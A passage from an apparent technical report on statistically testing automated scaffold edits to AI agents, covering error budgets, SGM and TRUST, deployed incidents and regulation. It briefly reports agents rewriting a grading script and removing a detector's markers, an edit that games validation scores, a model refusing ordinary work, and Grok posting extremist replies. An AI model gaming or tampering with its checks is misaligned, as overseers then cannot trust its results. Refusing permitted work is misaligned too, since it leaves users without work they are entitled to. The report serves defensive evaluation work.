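These numbers hold for one claim about one agent. Suppose a search produces 80 children that each act unsafely in exactly 1% of cases, and a developer runs 299 fresh tests on each. The chance that at least one child passes every test is $1-0.95^{80}$, or about 98%. The developer can guard against this with an *error budget*, a limit on the chance of making any false claim during the whole run. Splitting a 5% budget equally over 80 changes leaves 0.0625% for each. Each child must then pass 735 tests without a failure, for a total of 58,800 tests across the run.

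A rule that allows no failures also rejects many good agents. A child agent with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the allowed rate, passes 299 tests without a failure 74% of the time, and 735 tests only 48% of the time. Allowing up to one failure in 473 tests gives the same 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% as allowing none in 299, and this child would pass 92% of the time.

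A fixed limit can also miss a regression. An agent whose rate rises from 0.1% to 0.8% is still below 1%, although it now does harm eight times as often. To detect a rise from $p_1$ to $p_2$, a developer has to test both versions, and the number of tests per version is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. The formula gives about 2,300 tests per version for a rise from 1% to 2%, and about 200 per version for a rise from 10% to 20%.

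### Comparing two versions on the same cases

Some test cases are harder than others, so two versions tested on different cases may score differently for that reason alone. Running both versions on the same cases removes this source of error. Suppose the parent fails 20 of 1,000 shared cases and the child fails 28. If 16 of those failures are common to both, the child newly fails 12 cases and newly passes 4.

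A test that ignores the pairing compares 2.0% with 2.8% and gives a p-value of about 0.24. (The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two versions were equally safe.) The paired test uses only the 16 cases on which the versions differ. If the edit made no difference overall, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. A split of 12 to 4 or worse, in either direction, has a probability of

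$$2\times\frac{1820+560+120+16+1}{2^{16}} \approx 0.077.$$

The result just misses the usual 5% significance threshold. A one-sided test, which checks only whether the child is worse, gives a p-value of 0.038 and meets the threshold, so the developer should choose the test before seeing the data.

Whichever test the developer chooses, someone still has to read the 12 new failures. A leaked password and a slightly careless email each count as one failure when the p-value is calculated. If eight of the failures involve the same edited tool, that tool is a probable cause, which the developer couldn't learn from the p-value.

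Small samples can also make an edit look successful. In *HARBOR*, Sengupta and Wang (2026) tuned a coding agent's scaffold by hand in four rounds on 89 terminal tasks. They write that one configuration "cleanly" beat the baseline, solving 17 tasks to the baseline's 15. Even if it solved the same 15 tasks and two more, the exact paired p-value would be 0.5. Later additions lowered the score to 13 and then 12, but even the fall from 17 to 12 has a p-value of at least 0.06.

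### Repeated runs and fallible judges

Random variation between runs can produce many new failures. If both versions fail each of 1,000 cases 10% of the time, a single run of each will show about 90 new failures and 90 new passes. The paired test allows for this because chance produces about as many new passes as new failures, but a reviewer who reads individual failures can mistake them for regressions.

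When reviewers rerun the newly failed cases on both versions, they should leave the original runs out of the count, because they selected those cases for the child's failure and the parent's success in those runs. A few repeats may not be enough. If the agent acts unsafely in 10% of runs on a case, reviewers need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the unsafe behavior at least once.

Repeats can't replace different cases, however. Running 30 cases ten times gives 300 results, but they describe only those 30 cases. For estimating an average failure rate from $m$ cases with $k$ runs each, the number of equivalent independent tests is

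$$\frac{mk}{1+(k-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same case. With 100 cases, ten runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 runs are worth about 180 independent tests. Rewordings of a single attack have the same weakness.

Automated judges add errors. Suppose a judge misses 10% of unsafe acts and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. If an agent's true rate of unsafe acts is 1%, the measured rate is about 1.9%, and more than half of the flags are false. If the true rate rises to 2%, the measured rate rises to about 2.8%. Detecting this increase takes about 4,500 tests per version, nearly twice as many as with a perfect judge. Missed acts also make a clean result weaker evidence, so the claim that needed 299 tests now needs 332.

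These figures assume that the judge makes the same errors on both versions, but an edit can change the judge's error rate. If the child writes longer answers and the judge's false-flag rate on them is 2% instead of 1%, the measured rate rises by a percentage point even though the agent is no less safe. Gringras found such scoring errors in the scaffold comparisons. People can check for them by reading every flagged run and a random sample of the unflagged runs from each version, without knowing which version produced them.

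### How small losses add up

A test that finds no significant difference between two versions doesn't show that they are equally safe, since a small test rarely finds any difference. A *non-inferiority test* instead assumes that the modified version is worse than a reference version by at least a stated margin. The modified version passes only if the data give strong enough evidence against that assumption.

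The smaller the increase in unsafe behavior a test must rule out, the more cases it needs. If the parent and child versions both act unsafely in 1% of cases, showing that the child's rate is less than 0.5 percentage points higher than the parent's takes about 4,900 tests per version, with a one-sided 5% error rate and an 80% chance of approval. Pairing the tests, by running both versions on the same cases, can reduce this number. If the two versions' outcomes differ on only 1% of the shared cases, about 2,500 cases are enough.

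Even with a small margin, a rule that compares each child only with its parent allows the gradual decline described earlier. If each accepted change lowers the score by 0.5 points, 20 of them lower it by 10 points, even if every test was correct. Medical statisticians call this *bio-creep*. It can happen in drug trials when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last approved one.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the problem for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. The US Food and Drug Administration had proposed letting manufacturers update such software under a protocol agreed in advance. Feng and colleagues simulated several protocols for a program that classifies patients as sick or healthy. A new version had to be better on either sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) or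 specificity (the share of healthy people it clears), and no more than five percentage points worse on the other.

In one simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next. In another, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between periods of decline and improvement. The table shows the average sensitivity of the last approved version.

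| Protocol | Steadily declining proposals | Proposals that improve, then fluctuate |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing only with the latest version allowed a loss of seven points in the first simulation. Comparing only with the original prevented that loss, but in the second simulation it allowed the software to lose earlier gains, because the original was so poor that even a much weaker version outperformed it. Feng and colleagues propose comparing with every approved version, which worked in both simulations.

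If a search has reduced an agent's attack success rate from 25% to 5%, comparing new versions only with the original agent would allow the rate to return to 25%, while comparing each version only with its parent would allow the rate to rise slowly over many edits. Using both comparisons prevents the worst outcome of each, although a gradual rise from the lowest rate achieved could still go unnoticed.

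The proposed protocol compares a candidate with the approved versions, oldest first, and stops at the first comparison the candidate fails. This order lets each comparison use the full error level instead of a share of it. The protocol also limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window, which was 15 rounds in the simulations. Error allowance used on old tests becomes available again when those tests leave the window. Without a window, the allowance would keep shrinking until the protocol could approve almost nothing. Feng and colleagues therefore suggest that human experts do a full analysis every couple of years and leave the updates in between to the automatic protocol.

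Their guarantees assume that the patients and the data stay similar over time. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, a 2020 paper on the same regulatory problem, gives the same warning about online testing. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues where the ranking of versions changed over time, the protocol approved versions that were worse on average. Specificity over the whole run averaged 68.7%, compared with 71.1% for software that was never updated. For agents, new attacks can change the ranking in the same way. A developer who adds new attacks to the test set therefore has to run the old reference versions on them too, because the stored scores cover only the old cases.

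### How a held-out set leaks into the search

Fresh test cases are expensive, so developers tend to reuse a held-out set. Each reuse leaks some information about the set into the search, even if the proposer receives only a score.

Suppose a held-out set has 100 yes/no questions. Someone who hasn't seen the questions fills in 80 answer sheets at random and learns each sheet's score. They reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below 50, then take the majority answer to each question. The combined sheet should score about 76% on the held-out set but only 50% on new questions. It does better on the held-out set because the 80 scores contain a lot of information about that set's answers. A search that merges edits with good held-out scores can unintentionally exploit the same kind of information.

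The leak is more direct when the proposer sees the cases. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, ran a search that used the same 20 examples to propose and to accept changes. The agent answered questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. After ten rounds, its score on those 20 examples had risen by 24.4 points on average. On 100 separate test questions, the gain peaked at 5.1 points after the first round and became a loss of 2.2 points by the tenth.

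One accepted edit saved a question about a Lady Gaga album and its correct answer in the agent's memory. The agent then answered that question correctly when it came up again. But other questions containing the word "album" also triggered the memory, which reduced the number of articles the agent received. For a question about a Korean boy band, this removed the article the agent needed. Over the whole test set, the edit made 13 answers worse and none better.

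In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed placing a program between the analyst and the held-out set. When the analyst requests a score, the program compares the score on the training data with the score on the held-out set. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training score, which reveals very little about the held-out cases. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and counts that answer against a limit. The analyst can use the same held-out set for many questions this way, provided that few of them expose overfitting. Once the limit is reached, the analyst needs new data.

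For an agent search, the search set would take the place of the training data. The noise has to be large enough to hide individual cases, which is a serious drawback in a small safety test where one or two failures decide the result. Feng and colleagues also point out that such methods can't evaluate a modification that needs measurements nobody has collected before. For instance, an edit that gives an agent a new email tool needs new test cases about email. Fresh cases are the simpler solution when deciding whether to release an agent.

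### Statistical Gödel Machines

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (SGM; Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test. SGM lets the proposer try out ideas freely on development data, then confirms changes in a separate step. Before confirming a change, the system locks in the child (the modified version), the parent (the current one), the score and the test, and reserves part of the error budget. It then runs both versions on newly sampled cases and adopts the child only if the test shows an improvement. A failed or interrupted attempt still uses up its share of the budget.

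If $\alpha_k$ is the error allowed at attempt $k$ and $\delta$ the total, the allowances only have to satisfy $\sum_k \alpha_k \le \delta$. An equal split requires knowing the number of attempts in advance. One alternative is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)},$$

which never exceeds the total, however long the search runs. Applied to the earlier example of clean safety tests, with $\delta$ at 5%, it would require 368 tests for the first child, 766 for the tenth and 1,172 for the eightieth.

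SGM can use a test that works like a series of bets. Let $X_i$ be the child's score minus the parent's on case $i$, between $-1$ and 1. The system starts with a capital of 1 and repeatedly bets a fraction $\lambda$ of it that the child will do better, so after $n$ cases it has

$$E_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1+\lambda X_i).$$

If the child is no better than the parent, the capital is not expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha_k$ is at most $\alpha_k$. The system can therefore check after every case and stop as soon as the capital reaches this threshold. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and an error level of 5%, the capital has to reach 20, which takes at least 17 wins.

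The chance of adopting even one change that doesn't improve the score is at most $\delta$. This guarantee holds only if the confirmation cases are a fair sample that the proposer could not anticipate, and if the child can't alter the evaluator, the confirmation data or the record of how much of the budget has been used.

The paper first appeared in October 2025, but the results here come from a 2026 revision, which treats the earlier learning runs as exploratory. In one experiment, a search adjusted the settings of a numerical integration program over 40 rounds. Accepting every change that did better on eight sampled tasks let in at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. SGM let in none, and its final success rate was slightly higher (77.7% against 75.8%), but it needed about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary test of each change at the 5% level, with no overall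 error budget, also let in none and needed slightly fewer evaluations than SGM. At a stricter accuracy requirement, even the eight-task rule let in no useless or harmful changes, so the extra testing gained nothing.

A second experiment used invented changes with known effects. SGM adopted at least one non-improving change in at most 0.2% of runs, compared with 3.4% to 4.0% for the test without a budget. Nearly all the changes behind this difference had no effect, so the budget prevented very little harm. It also blocked useful changes. In the setting where improvements were smallest, SGM accepted 0.3 improvements per run, while the test without a budget accepted 1.3.

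Finally, Wu and colleagues tried SGM on an image classifier, with 25,000 sampled comparisons for each decision. The system adopted the first change, which raised accuracy by 11.9 points, and rejected the second, whose small gain on the development data did not reappear in confirmation. These decisions show that the procedure works in practice, but two are too few to show how often it makes mistakes. None of the experiments involved a language-model agent.

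SGM would need an adjustment to serve as a safety rule, because it counts accepting a change with no effect on the score as an error. An edit that adds a useful tool and leaves safety unchanged should pass a safety test. A developer could use SGM for the task score and a non-inferiority test for safety, splitting the error budget between them.

### Limiting the share of bad changes

Gao and colleagues argue that a rule designed to prevent any mistake over a whole run is too cautious. Their method, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted changes that lose at least a stated margin $\varepsilon$. In the main experiments, the margin was 10 points and the permitted share was 30%.

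TRUST also separates the proposer from the decision and uses a betting test. Its error level depends on past successes:

$$\alpha_t = \min\{\alpha_{\max},\ \rho_t B_t (R_{t-1}+1)\},$$

where $B_t$ is the remaining budget, $\rho_t$ the fraction to spend in round $t$, $R_{t-1}$ the number of changes accepted so far, and $\alpha_{\max}$ a fixed ceiling. With an even split of a 30% budget over 30 rounds, the first change gets an error level of 1%. After four accepted changes the level is 5%, because one mistake now makes up a smaller share of the total.

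A language model reads each proposal and the history of the run, then recommends using more or less of the budget on that proposal. The guarantee holds even if the recommendations are bad, because the system fixes the error level before testing. The recommendations may not help much. In the only comparison, the final score was 44.9% with them and 43.8% without them, a difference smaller than the standard error of either score.

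The experiments covered two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, with two base models and five runs for each combination. In each round, the system drew up to 40 cases from the same pool of 200. A separate set of 300 cases measured the true effects. The table shows averages over the six combinations. It includes PACE, a betting test that controls the error for one change at a time, and the better of two versions of SGM.

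| Rule | Gain on test cases | Accepted changes that did not help |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any higher score | 23.6 points | 45.6% |
| PACE | 22.4 points | 1.1% |
| SGM | 2.8 points | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.8% |

The simplest rule gained nearly as much as TRUST but accepted many bad changes. In one case, the proposer instructed a programming agent to stop once it expected its program to pass the first example. On 40 validation problems, four scores rose, two fell and the average went up by four points, so the rule accepted the edit. On the 300 test problems, the average fell from 75.1% to 67.0%.

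The comparison with SGM is less informative. With at most 40 cases, the better version of SGM needed a measured gain of more than 32 points to accept its first candidate and about 47 points by the tenth attempt, so it had almost no chance of accepting ordinary improvements. TRUST only had to show that a change did not lower performance by 10 points, which is a much weaker claim. When Gao and colleagues set this margin to zero in one of the six combinations, TRUST accepted nothing either. The starting agents also had deliberate weaknesses, such as an instruction to use only the first article title, so large improvements were unusually easy to find.

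TRUST compares each child only with its parent, so its margin permits the kind of decline that Feng and colleagues describe. Five accepted changes could each lower the score by nine points without any of them counting as a mistake. The observed losses were tiny, but a developer can't assume the same for rare unsafe acts. A 10-point margin would allow an attack success rate to rise from 1% to almost 11% in one step.

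The guarantee also assumes a limit on how much reusing cases can raise a bad candidate's score. The default setting allows about two points, and Gao and colleagues say they have no method for finding the right value from data. In the combination they examined, an average of 23% of accepted changes did not help when no correction was used, compared with 10% at the default setting.

### What the guarantees leave out

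Both methods certify an average score on a stated collection of cases. Wu and colleagues write that their result does not limit catastrophic losses in rare cases. A developer can address this by testing for severe failures separately and setting a separate limit on them, but only for failures someone has anticipated.

Attackers also choose their cases, so an attack success rate below 1% on a fixed test set is weak evidence about whether someone will succeed by trying hundreds of variations and keeping the one that works. To estimate this, the developer has to let testers search for attacks against each version with equal effort and count how often the search succeeds.

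An agent can be unsafe even when the statistics from its tests are correct. Roesner and Kohno's contaminated agents scored perfectly on a clean benchmark but kept their security flaw. More clean cases would have narrowed the confidence interval around the perfect score without revealing the flaw.

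## Deployed systems: incidents, release records and rules

Companies publish little about automated scaffold search in deployed products. Some sell tools for it, and a few say they run it. But no public record seems to list the edits a search made to a deployed agent, the tests each edit passed and how the edited agent performed in use. The well-documented failures in products followed changes that people made.

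### Automated edits in products

The most detailed survey, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), is based on interviews with 20 teams and survey responses from the developers of 86 agents in production or pilot use. Of the 53 developers who described how they write system prompts, 9% used a prompt optimiser and 79% wrote prompts by hand, sometimes with a model's help. Only one of the 20 interviewed teams had explored automated optimisation. The researchers recruited mainly through their own networks and events, so these figures are not industry-wide rates. The survey also predates the scaffold optimisers of 2026.

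Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no set of test tasks with expected answers. They relied on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. The interviewed teams also said they put quality and correctness ahead of security.

Automated prompt editing is now a commercial product. In April 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) released a preview of a service that reads records of an agent's real sessions and writes new system prompts and tool descriptions. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore launches capabilities for optimizing agent performance in preview* (2026), the customer can test each suggestion on fixed test cases or live traffic, and must approve it before release. The customer chooses one evaluator as the reward signal, according to AWS's documentation page *Recommendations*.

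The earlier argument about burdensome safeguards applies here if the chosen evaluator measures only completed tasks. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore introduces new optimization capabilities to continuously improve agents* (2026) explains that the service also links its suggestions to failures it has observed. Like the logs in that argument, these failures show only one side of a safeguard's effects. A customer who approves a suggestion will notice a loss of safety only if they have set up a test for it.

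Other developers describe systems with more autonomy. *Autonomous Agent Learning in Production* (2026), a workshop paper from the company LithosAI, presents what it calls a "fully autonomous optimizer" driven by signals from production. The GEPA project's list of uses includes Nous Research's Hermes Agent, which evolves its own skills, prompts and code. These descriptions come from people who build or promote the systems and are not evidence of how the agents behave in use.

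*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank used an automated search, GEPA, to rewrite the prompts of the language models that judge customer conversations. People edit the agent itself, and the judges' scores help decide which versions reach customers.

The search made the judges more accurate, but they still made mistakes. On held-out conversations, the accuracy of a judge that checks the agent's use of card-delivery data rose from 58.1% to 73.0%. The accuracy of another judge, which checks whether the agent verified the customer's input, rose from 68.9% to 88.9%, but always giving the most common answer would score 77.8%. The held-out set had only about 27 conversations, so the improved judge got three more right than this baseline would.

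Nubank first releases each new version to between 1% and 5% of customers. Versions of its card-delivery agent that had fewer failures before release generally had more satisfied customers afterwards. That supports using the judges to improve service, but satisfaction is a poor measure of safety, because a customer may be happy with an agent that skips an identity check.

The coding product Cursor uses models to help maintain its own scaffold. *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes a weekly job in which a model searches the logs for new faults and files tickets. The team then starts agents to write many of the fixes. The repair is automated but directed by people, and versions of the scaffold do not compete for a score.

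Heule and Katz compare scaffold changes on benchmarks and in A/B tests. They measure how much of the code an agent writes stays in the user's project and whether the user's next message suggests satisfaction. They describe no safety tests. When a model began refusing work as its context filled up, they reduced the refusals by adjusting the prompt. An edit that discourages one kind of refusal could also make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, which is a good reason to repeat the tests on those requests.

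### Faults that followed human edits

Human edits show how much a small change to a prompt or control program can alter a product, though they can't show what an automated search would do. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, provides two examples from 2025.

In February, users noticed an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI makes the prompt public. According to Fortune (2025), xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee and said the company reverted the edit once people pointed it out. He did not say whether the edit was tested before release. Publishing the prompt helped because the instruction was explicit, so readers could object to it without measuring its effect.

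The July failure was harder to foresee from the text. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to Grok's surrounding code reactivated a set of old instructions. Grok then posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Staff noticed the replies the next morning, and xAI disabled the chatbot after the update had been live for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation.

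xAI says it found the cause by removing instructions and running experiments. It blamed three lines, which told Grok to speak bluntly without fear of offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together, according to xAI, they led Grok to copy extremist views from the conversation. The company removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. In the passages that Engadget quotes, xAI describes no tests before the update and gives no results from its experiments, so outsiders can't check how much each line contributed.

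An instruction to match a user's tone becomes dangerous when the user is an extremist and another instruction discourages restraint, even though the tone instruction looks harmless on its own. The return of old instructions resembles what Pelleriti and colleagues found in program searches, where deleted code reappeared.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives a fuller account of three changes to its coding agent, Claude Code, in spring 2026. It concerns quality rather than safety, but it describes the checks that failed to stop each change.

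| Change | Checks before release | How the fault came to light | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March: lowered the default amount of thinking from high to medium | Internal tests found slightly weaker results and much shorter delays | Users complained | Anthropic restored a higher default on 7 April |
| 26 March: cleared old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour, but a bug kept clearing it at every later turn | Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by staff | Users reported forgetfulness, and engineers took over a week to find the cause | Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April |
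| 16 April: told the agent to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually at most 100 in its final answer | Several weeks of internal testing, with no regression in the chosen evaluations | Engineers removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations | Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April |

The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. Two unrelated experiments also made the memory bug hard to reproduce, one of them by hiding it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact version customers receive.

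One of the broader evaluations of the length limit showed a 3% drop for two models. A drop that small is easy to miss because, by the formula in the statistics section, reliably detecting a fall from 50% to 47% takes about 4,300 tasks per version in an unpaired comparison. The post gives neither the number of tasks nor the number of evaluations, so chance may account for some of the drop.

The two companies draw different conclusions about retesting. Gupta and colleagues write that changing one step of a routine doesn't require retesting the whole prompt. Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. The length limit supports Anthropic's approach, because it reduced code quality, and a test of message length wouldn't have detected that.

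Broad task benchmarks also miss some changes in an agent's behavior. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* recommends adding tests of single observable actions, such as whether an agent asks a question when a request is ambiguous. Such a test could catch an edit that makes the agent guess whether it has approval instead of asking, even if the agent still finishes its tasks.

Complaints were the first warning of at least two of the three changes in Claude Code. Users notice a forgetful agent within hours, but a safety regression may produce no complaints, because an agent that has become easier to attack works normally until somebody attacks it.

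### A release gate over 38 runs

Some developers require each new version to pass a set of tests before release. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, Maiorano (2026) recorded four weeks of release decisions based on such tests for a marketing assistant made of eight cooperating agents. The record covers 38 test runs and more than 20 internal releases, during which the test set grew from 59 cases to 133. The system had human developers and had not yet reached outside customers.

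A version had to meet five conditions:

- It completed at least 80% of its tasks.
- It kept track of context in at least 90% of research conversations.
- 95% of its responses took less than 15 seconds.
- It passed at least 95% of its safety tests.
- It cited sources in at least 80% of the answers that needed them.

The gate rejected the version if any result fell below 70% of its target. A smaller shortfall put the release on hold until a person reviewed it.

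The gate approved 36 runs, put none on hold and rejected the first two, in which only half of the answers that needed sources cited them. Before the study, the system had cited sources in 88% to 95% of such answers, so this was probably a regression. Both runs had the same score on this measure, so the same fault may well have caused both rejections.

Maiorano reports that the gate would have approved both severe failures without the citation rule. But a "severe failure" here means a result that the gate's own limits reject, and only the citation rule rejected anything, so the comparison doesn't show that citations predict harm to users better than the other measures do.

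The safety condition rejected nothing, and the published results suggest that it barely responded to changes in the system. The safety score was 97.0% in all nine runs with 59 cases and 96.0% in all eight runs with 106 cases, and it was just as constant for every other size of test set. If an agent's answers vary, its score would normally vary too over several weeks of releases. The same few cases may have failed every time, or the scoring may have missed changes in behaviour.

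The gate also used fixed limits, so it could approve a version that was less safe than its predecessor. For example, a version that scored 95% would pass even if its predecessor had scored 98% on the same safety tests.

To check the scoring, two people and a language model reviewed 60 answers without seeing the gate's decisions. One person agreed with the gate on 66.7% of them and the other on 63.3%. The second figure is no better than chance, given how often that person and the gate each approved answers. Some disagreement is harmless, because the gate also rejected answers that were good but slow. More worryingly, the language model rejected nine of the 40 answers the gate had accepted, for faults such as invented product features.

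The study comes from one developer testing his own system, and it has no data on how approved versions behaved with customers. It shows that regular testing is quick enough to be practical, with a median run of just under seven minutes, but it provides little evidence that this gate would catch a safety regression.

### Legal duties after a change

Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, warns that a new prompt or retrieval source can change a product's behaviour without any visible change to the main program's code. In regulated settings, a significant shift in behaviour may require a new assessment or a notice to the regulator, in addition to what the developer's own release process requires.

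The European Union's AI Act has the most general rule of this kind, which covers high-risk systems, including many used in hiring or credit scoring. Before selling such a system, providers must check it against the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

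A scaffold edit can qualify as a substantial modification because the definition doesn't depend on whether the model's weights have changed. The requirements cover accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and an edit that makes an agent obey planted instructions could affect the last two. Providers often have to test an edit to find out whether it has this effect, but the article on substantial modification doesn't prescribe a test for each edit.

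Article 43(4) also has an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. It is unclear whether an agent with fixed weights that rewrites its own prompts "continues to learn" in this sense. It is also doubtful that a provider can determine an edit in advance when no one has written it yet. A provider would have a better case for the exception if the documentation limited what the search may edit and stated the tests each version must pass.

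An amending law has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary and covers models rather than finished products. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the EU's AI Office a Model Report on each model that could pose large-scale risks. They must update the report when they have reason to think a material change has undermined their case for accepting those risks. The Code's examples of such changes include access to new tools and changes in how the model is built into other systems, so a better scaffold can trigger an update. For their most capable models, companies must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.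 A separate company that builds an agent on such a model has no reporting duty under this chapter.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most detailed procedure, but only for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission for each one. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, the plan has three parts:

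1. The description of modifications lists the planned changes and states whether software or people will carry them out.
2. The modification protocol sets out the data, tests and acceptance criteria for each change, and how updates reach users.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

The impact assessment compares each modified version with the device before any of the changes, which guards against the accumulated decline described in the statistics section. It also covers how one change affects another. The planned changes must be specific enough to test. Retuning the wording of one prompt within stated limits might qualify, but a search that can invent new tools probably would not.

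### The AI companies' own policies

The largest AI developers also have policies on when to test for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers agentic systems that substantially advance the frontier of capability, and significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model if the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply. A much better scaffold can therefore require a new evaluation, but OpenAI judges what counts as significant. In August 2026, Axios reported that the company planned to revise its rules (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*).

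Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy required a full reassessment after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other methods of getting more capability out of a model. Scaffold improvements are one such method, and the rule had the advantage of counting many small gains together. The policy's third version, in force since February 2026, relies on Risk Reports that Anthropic plans to publish every three to six months.

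Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, evaluators give a model scaffolding during tests to estimate in advance what systems built on it could do. DeepMind also reassesses later versions of a model that have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. Testing with scaffolding works only if the test scaffold is about as good as those that others build later, and the gains in *CyberEvolver* suggest that a search can produce a better one.

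All three policies concern dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. An edit that makes an ordinary assistant leak a customer's address would usually fall outside these policies.

### An agent that edits itself every hour

None of these rules clearly requires a safety test after every edit when an agent changes its own scaffold many times a day. The EU's definition of a substantial modification could cover a single edit, but the provider must first recognise that the edit matters. The Code of Practice and the company policies mostly apply to material or significant changes. Fifty small edits could each fall below that threshold even if their combined effect exceeds it.

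The FDA's procedure comes closest, because it can cover changes that software makes automatically and it sets the tests in advance. A developer outside medicine could voluntarily adopt the same structure by defining which parts the agent may edit, requiring a fixed set of tests for each release, and comparing every release with both the original version and the previous one.

Testing every edit would be slow but possible. In Maiorano's study, each additional test took about six seconds. Showing a failure rate below 1% takes 299 tests without a failure, or about half an hour at that speed. Testing 50 edits would take about 25 hours if the tests ran one after another. The developer could run tests in parallel, or let the agent edit a private copy all day and test only the version that customers will receive.

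## A safety review for one change, step by step

Nobody seems to have tested a complete review procedure on the edits that an ordinary search produces. Researchers have tested many of its possible parts, and several papers propose ways to combine them. An invented change shows how the parts could fit together and which are supported by evidence rather than only proposed.

### The change

A company uses an agent to tidy and repair files in its shared project folders. An automated search has produced a child that solves 46% of the search tasks, against 41% for its parent. Each version attempted 60 tasks five times, so the child succeeded in 138 of 300 runs and the parent in 123. The edit has three parts:

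- A retry loop lets the agent run shell commands when a step fails and try again up to five times. The parent had only a few file tools.
- The prompt has lost a line that told the agent to confirm with the user before deleting anything.
- A new log parser condenses the record of each run into a summary for the proposer and the developers.

The company wants to release this child, so it gets the full review. Its five-point gain is uncertain because the standard error would be about four points if all the runs were independent, and because the search picked this child for scoring well. The reviewer should get scores for both versions on held-out tasks before weighing the gain against any loss of safety.

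In *Code as Agent Harness*, Fu and colleagues propose that every edit come with a *change contract*. The contract names the component, the failure the edit should fix, the expected improvement, the properties it must preserve, a test that could prove it wrong, and a way to undo it. For the deleted line, the contract might say that the agent was running out of time while waiting for confirmation. That explains the edit's purpose to a reviewer, but it is a poor guide to what the edit might break, as the unpredicted regressions in *Agentic Harness Engineering* showed.

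### What the agent can reach, and where its feedback came from

The agent should not be able to edit the evaluator, the permissions, the raw logs or the safety tests. Good evidence supports this step, because agents in earlier experiments removed a detector's markers and rewrote a grading script. A reviewer can compare digital fingerprints of the protected files before and after each run, and try to overwrite those files from inside the agent's sandbox.

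Those attempts need to be repeated because the child has a shell, and shell commands don't go through the file tools. The parent's file tools refused to open anything outside the project folders, so nobody may have noticed that the agent's user account could write to the folder with the safety tests.

The search can edit the log parser, which is acceptable only if the sandbox keeps its own record of every command. The new parser keeps only the last attempt at each step. If the agent deletes a file on its second attempt at a step and succeeds on its third, the summary omits the deletion. Later proposals would then be based on incomplete evidence too.

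Next, the reviewer traces the tasks, reference answers and scores behind the edit, a step the poisoning experiments support. Here, the proposer had read the logs of four tasks in which the agent asked for confirmation, got no reply and ran out of time. The benchmark has no user to reply. The line failed because of the tasks' design, and adding a simulated user who answers questions would be a better remedy than deleting the line.

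In their survey of self-evolving coding agents, Zhou and colleagues prefer to select held-out tests by repository, date or type of fault, because a random split can put closely related tasks on both sides. In this case, the company could hold out whole project folders.

### Reading the diff

A model auditor can screen the complete diff at low cost, preferably without access to the child agent's score. A person should also read the diff, because the auditors tested so far missed some planted faults.

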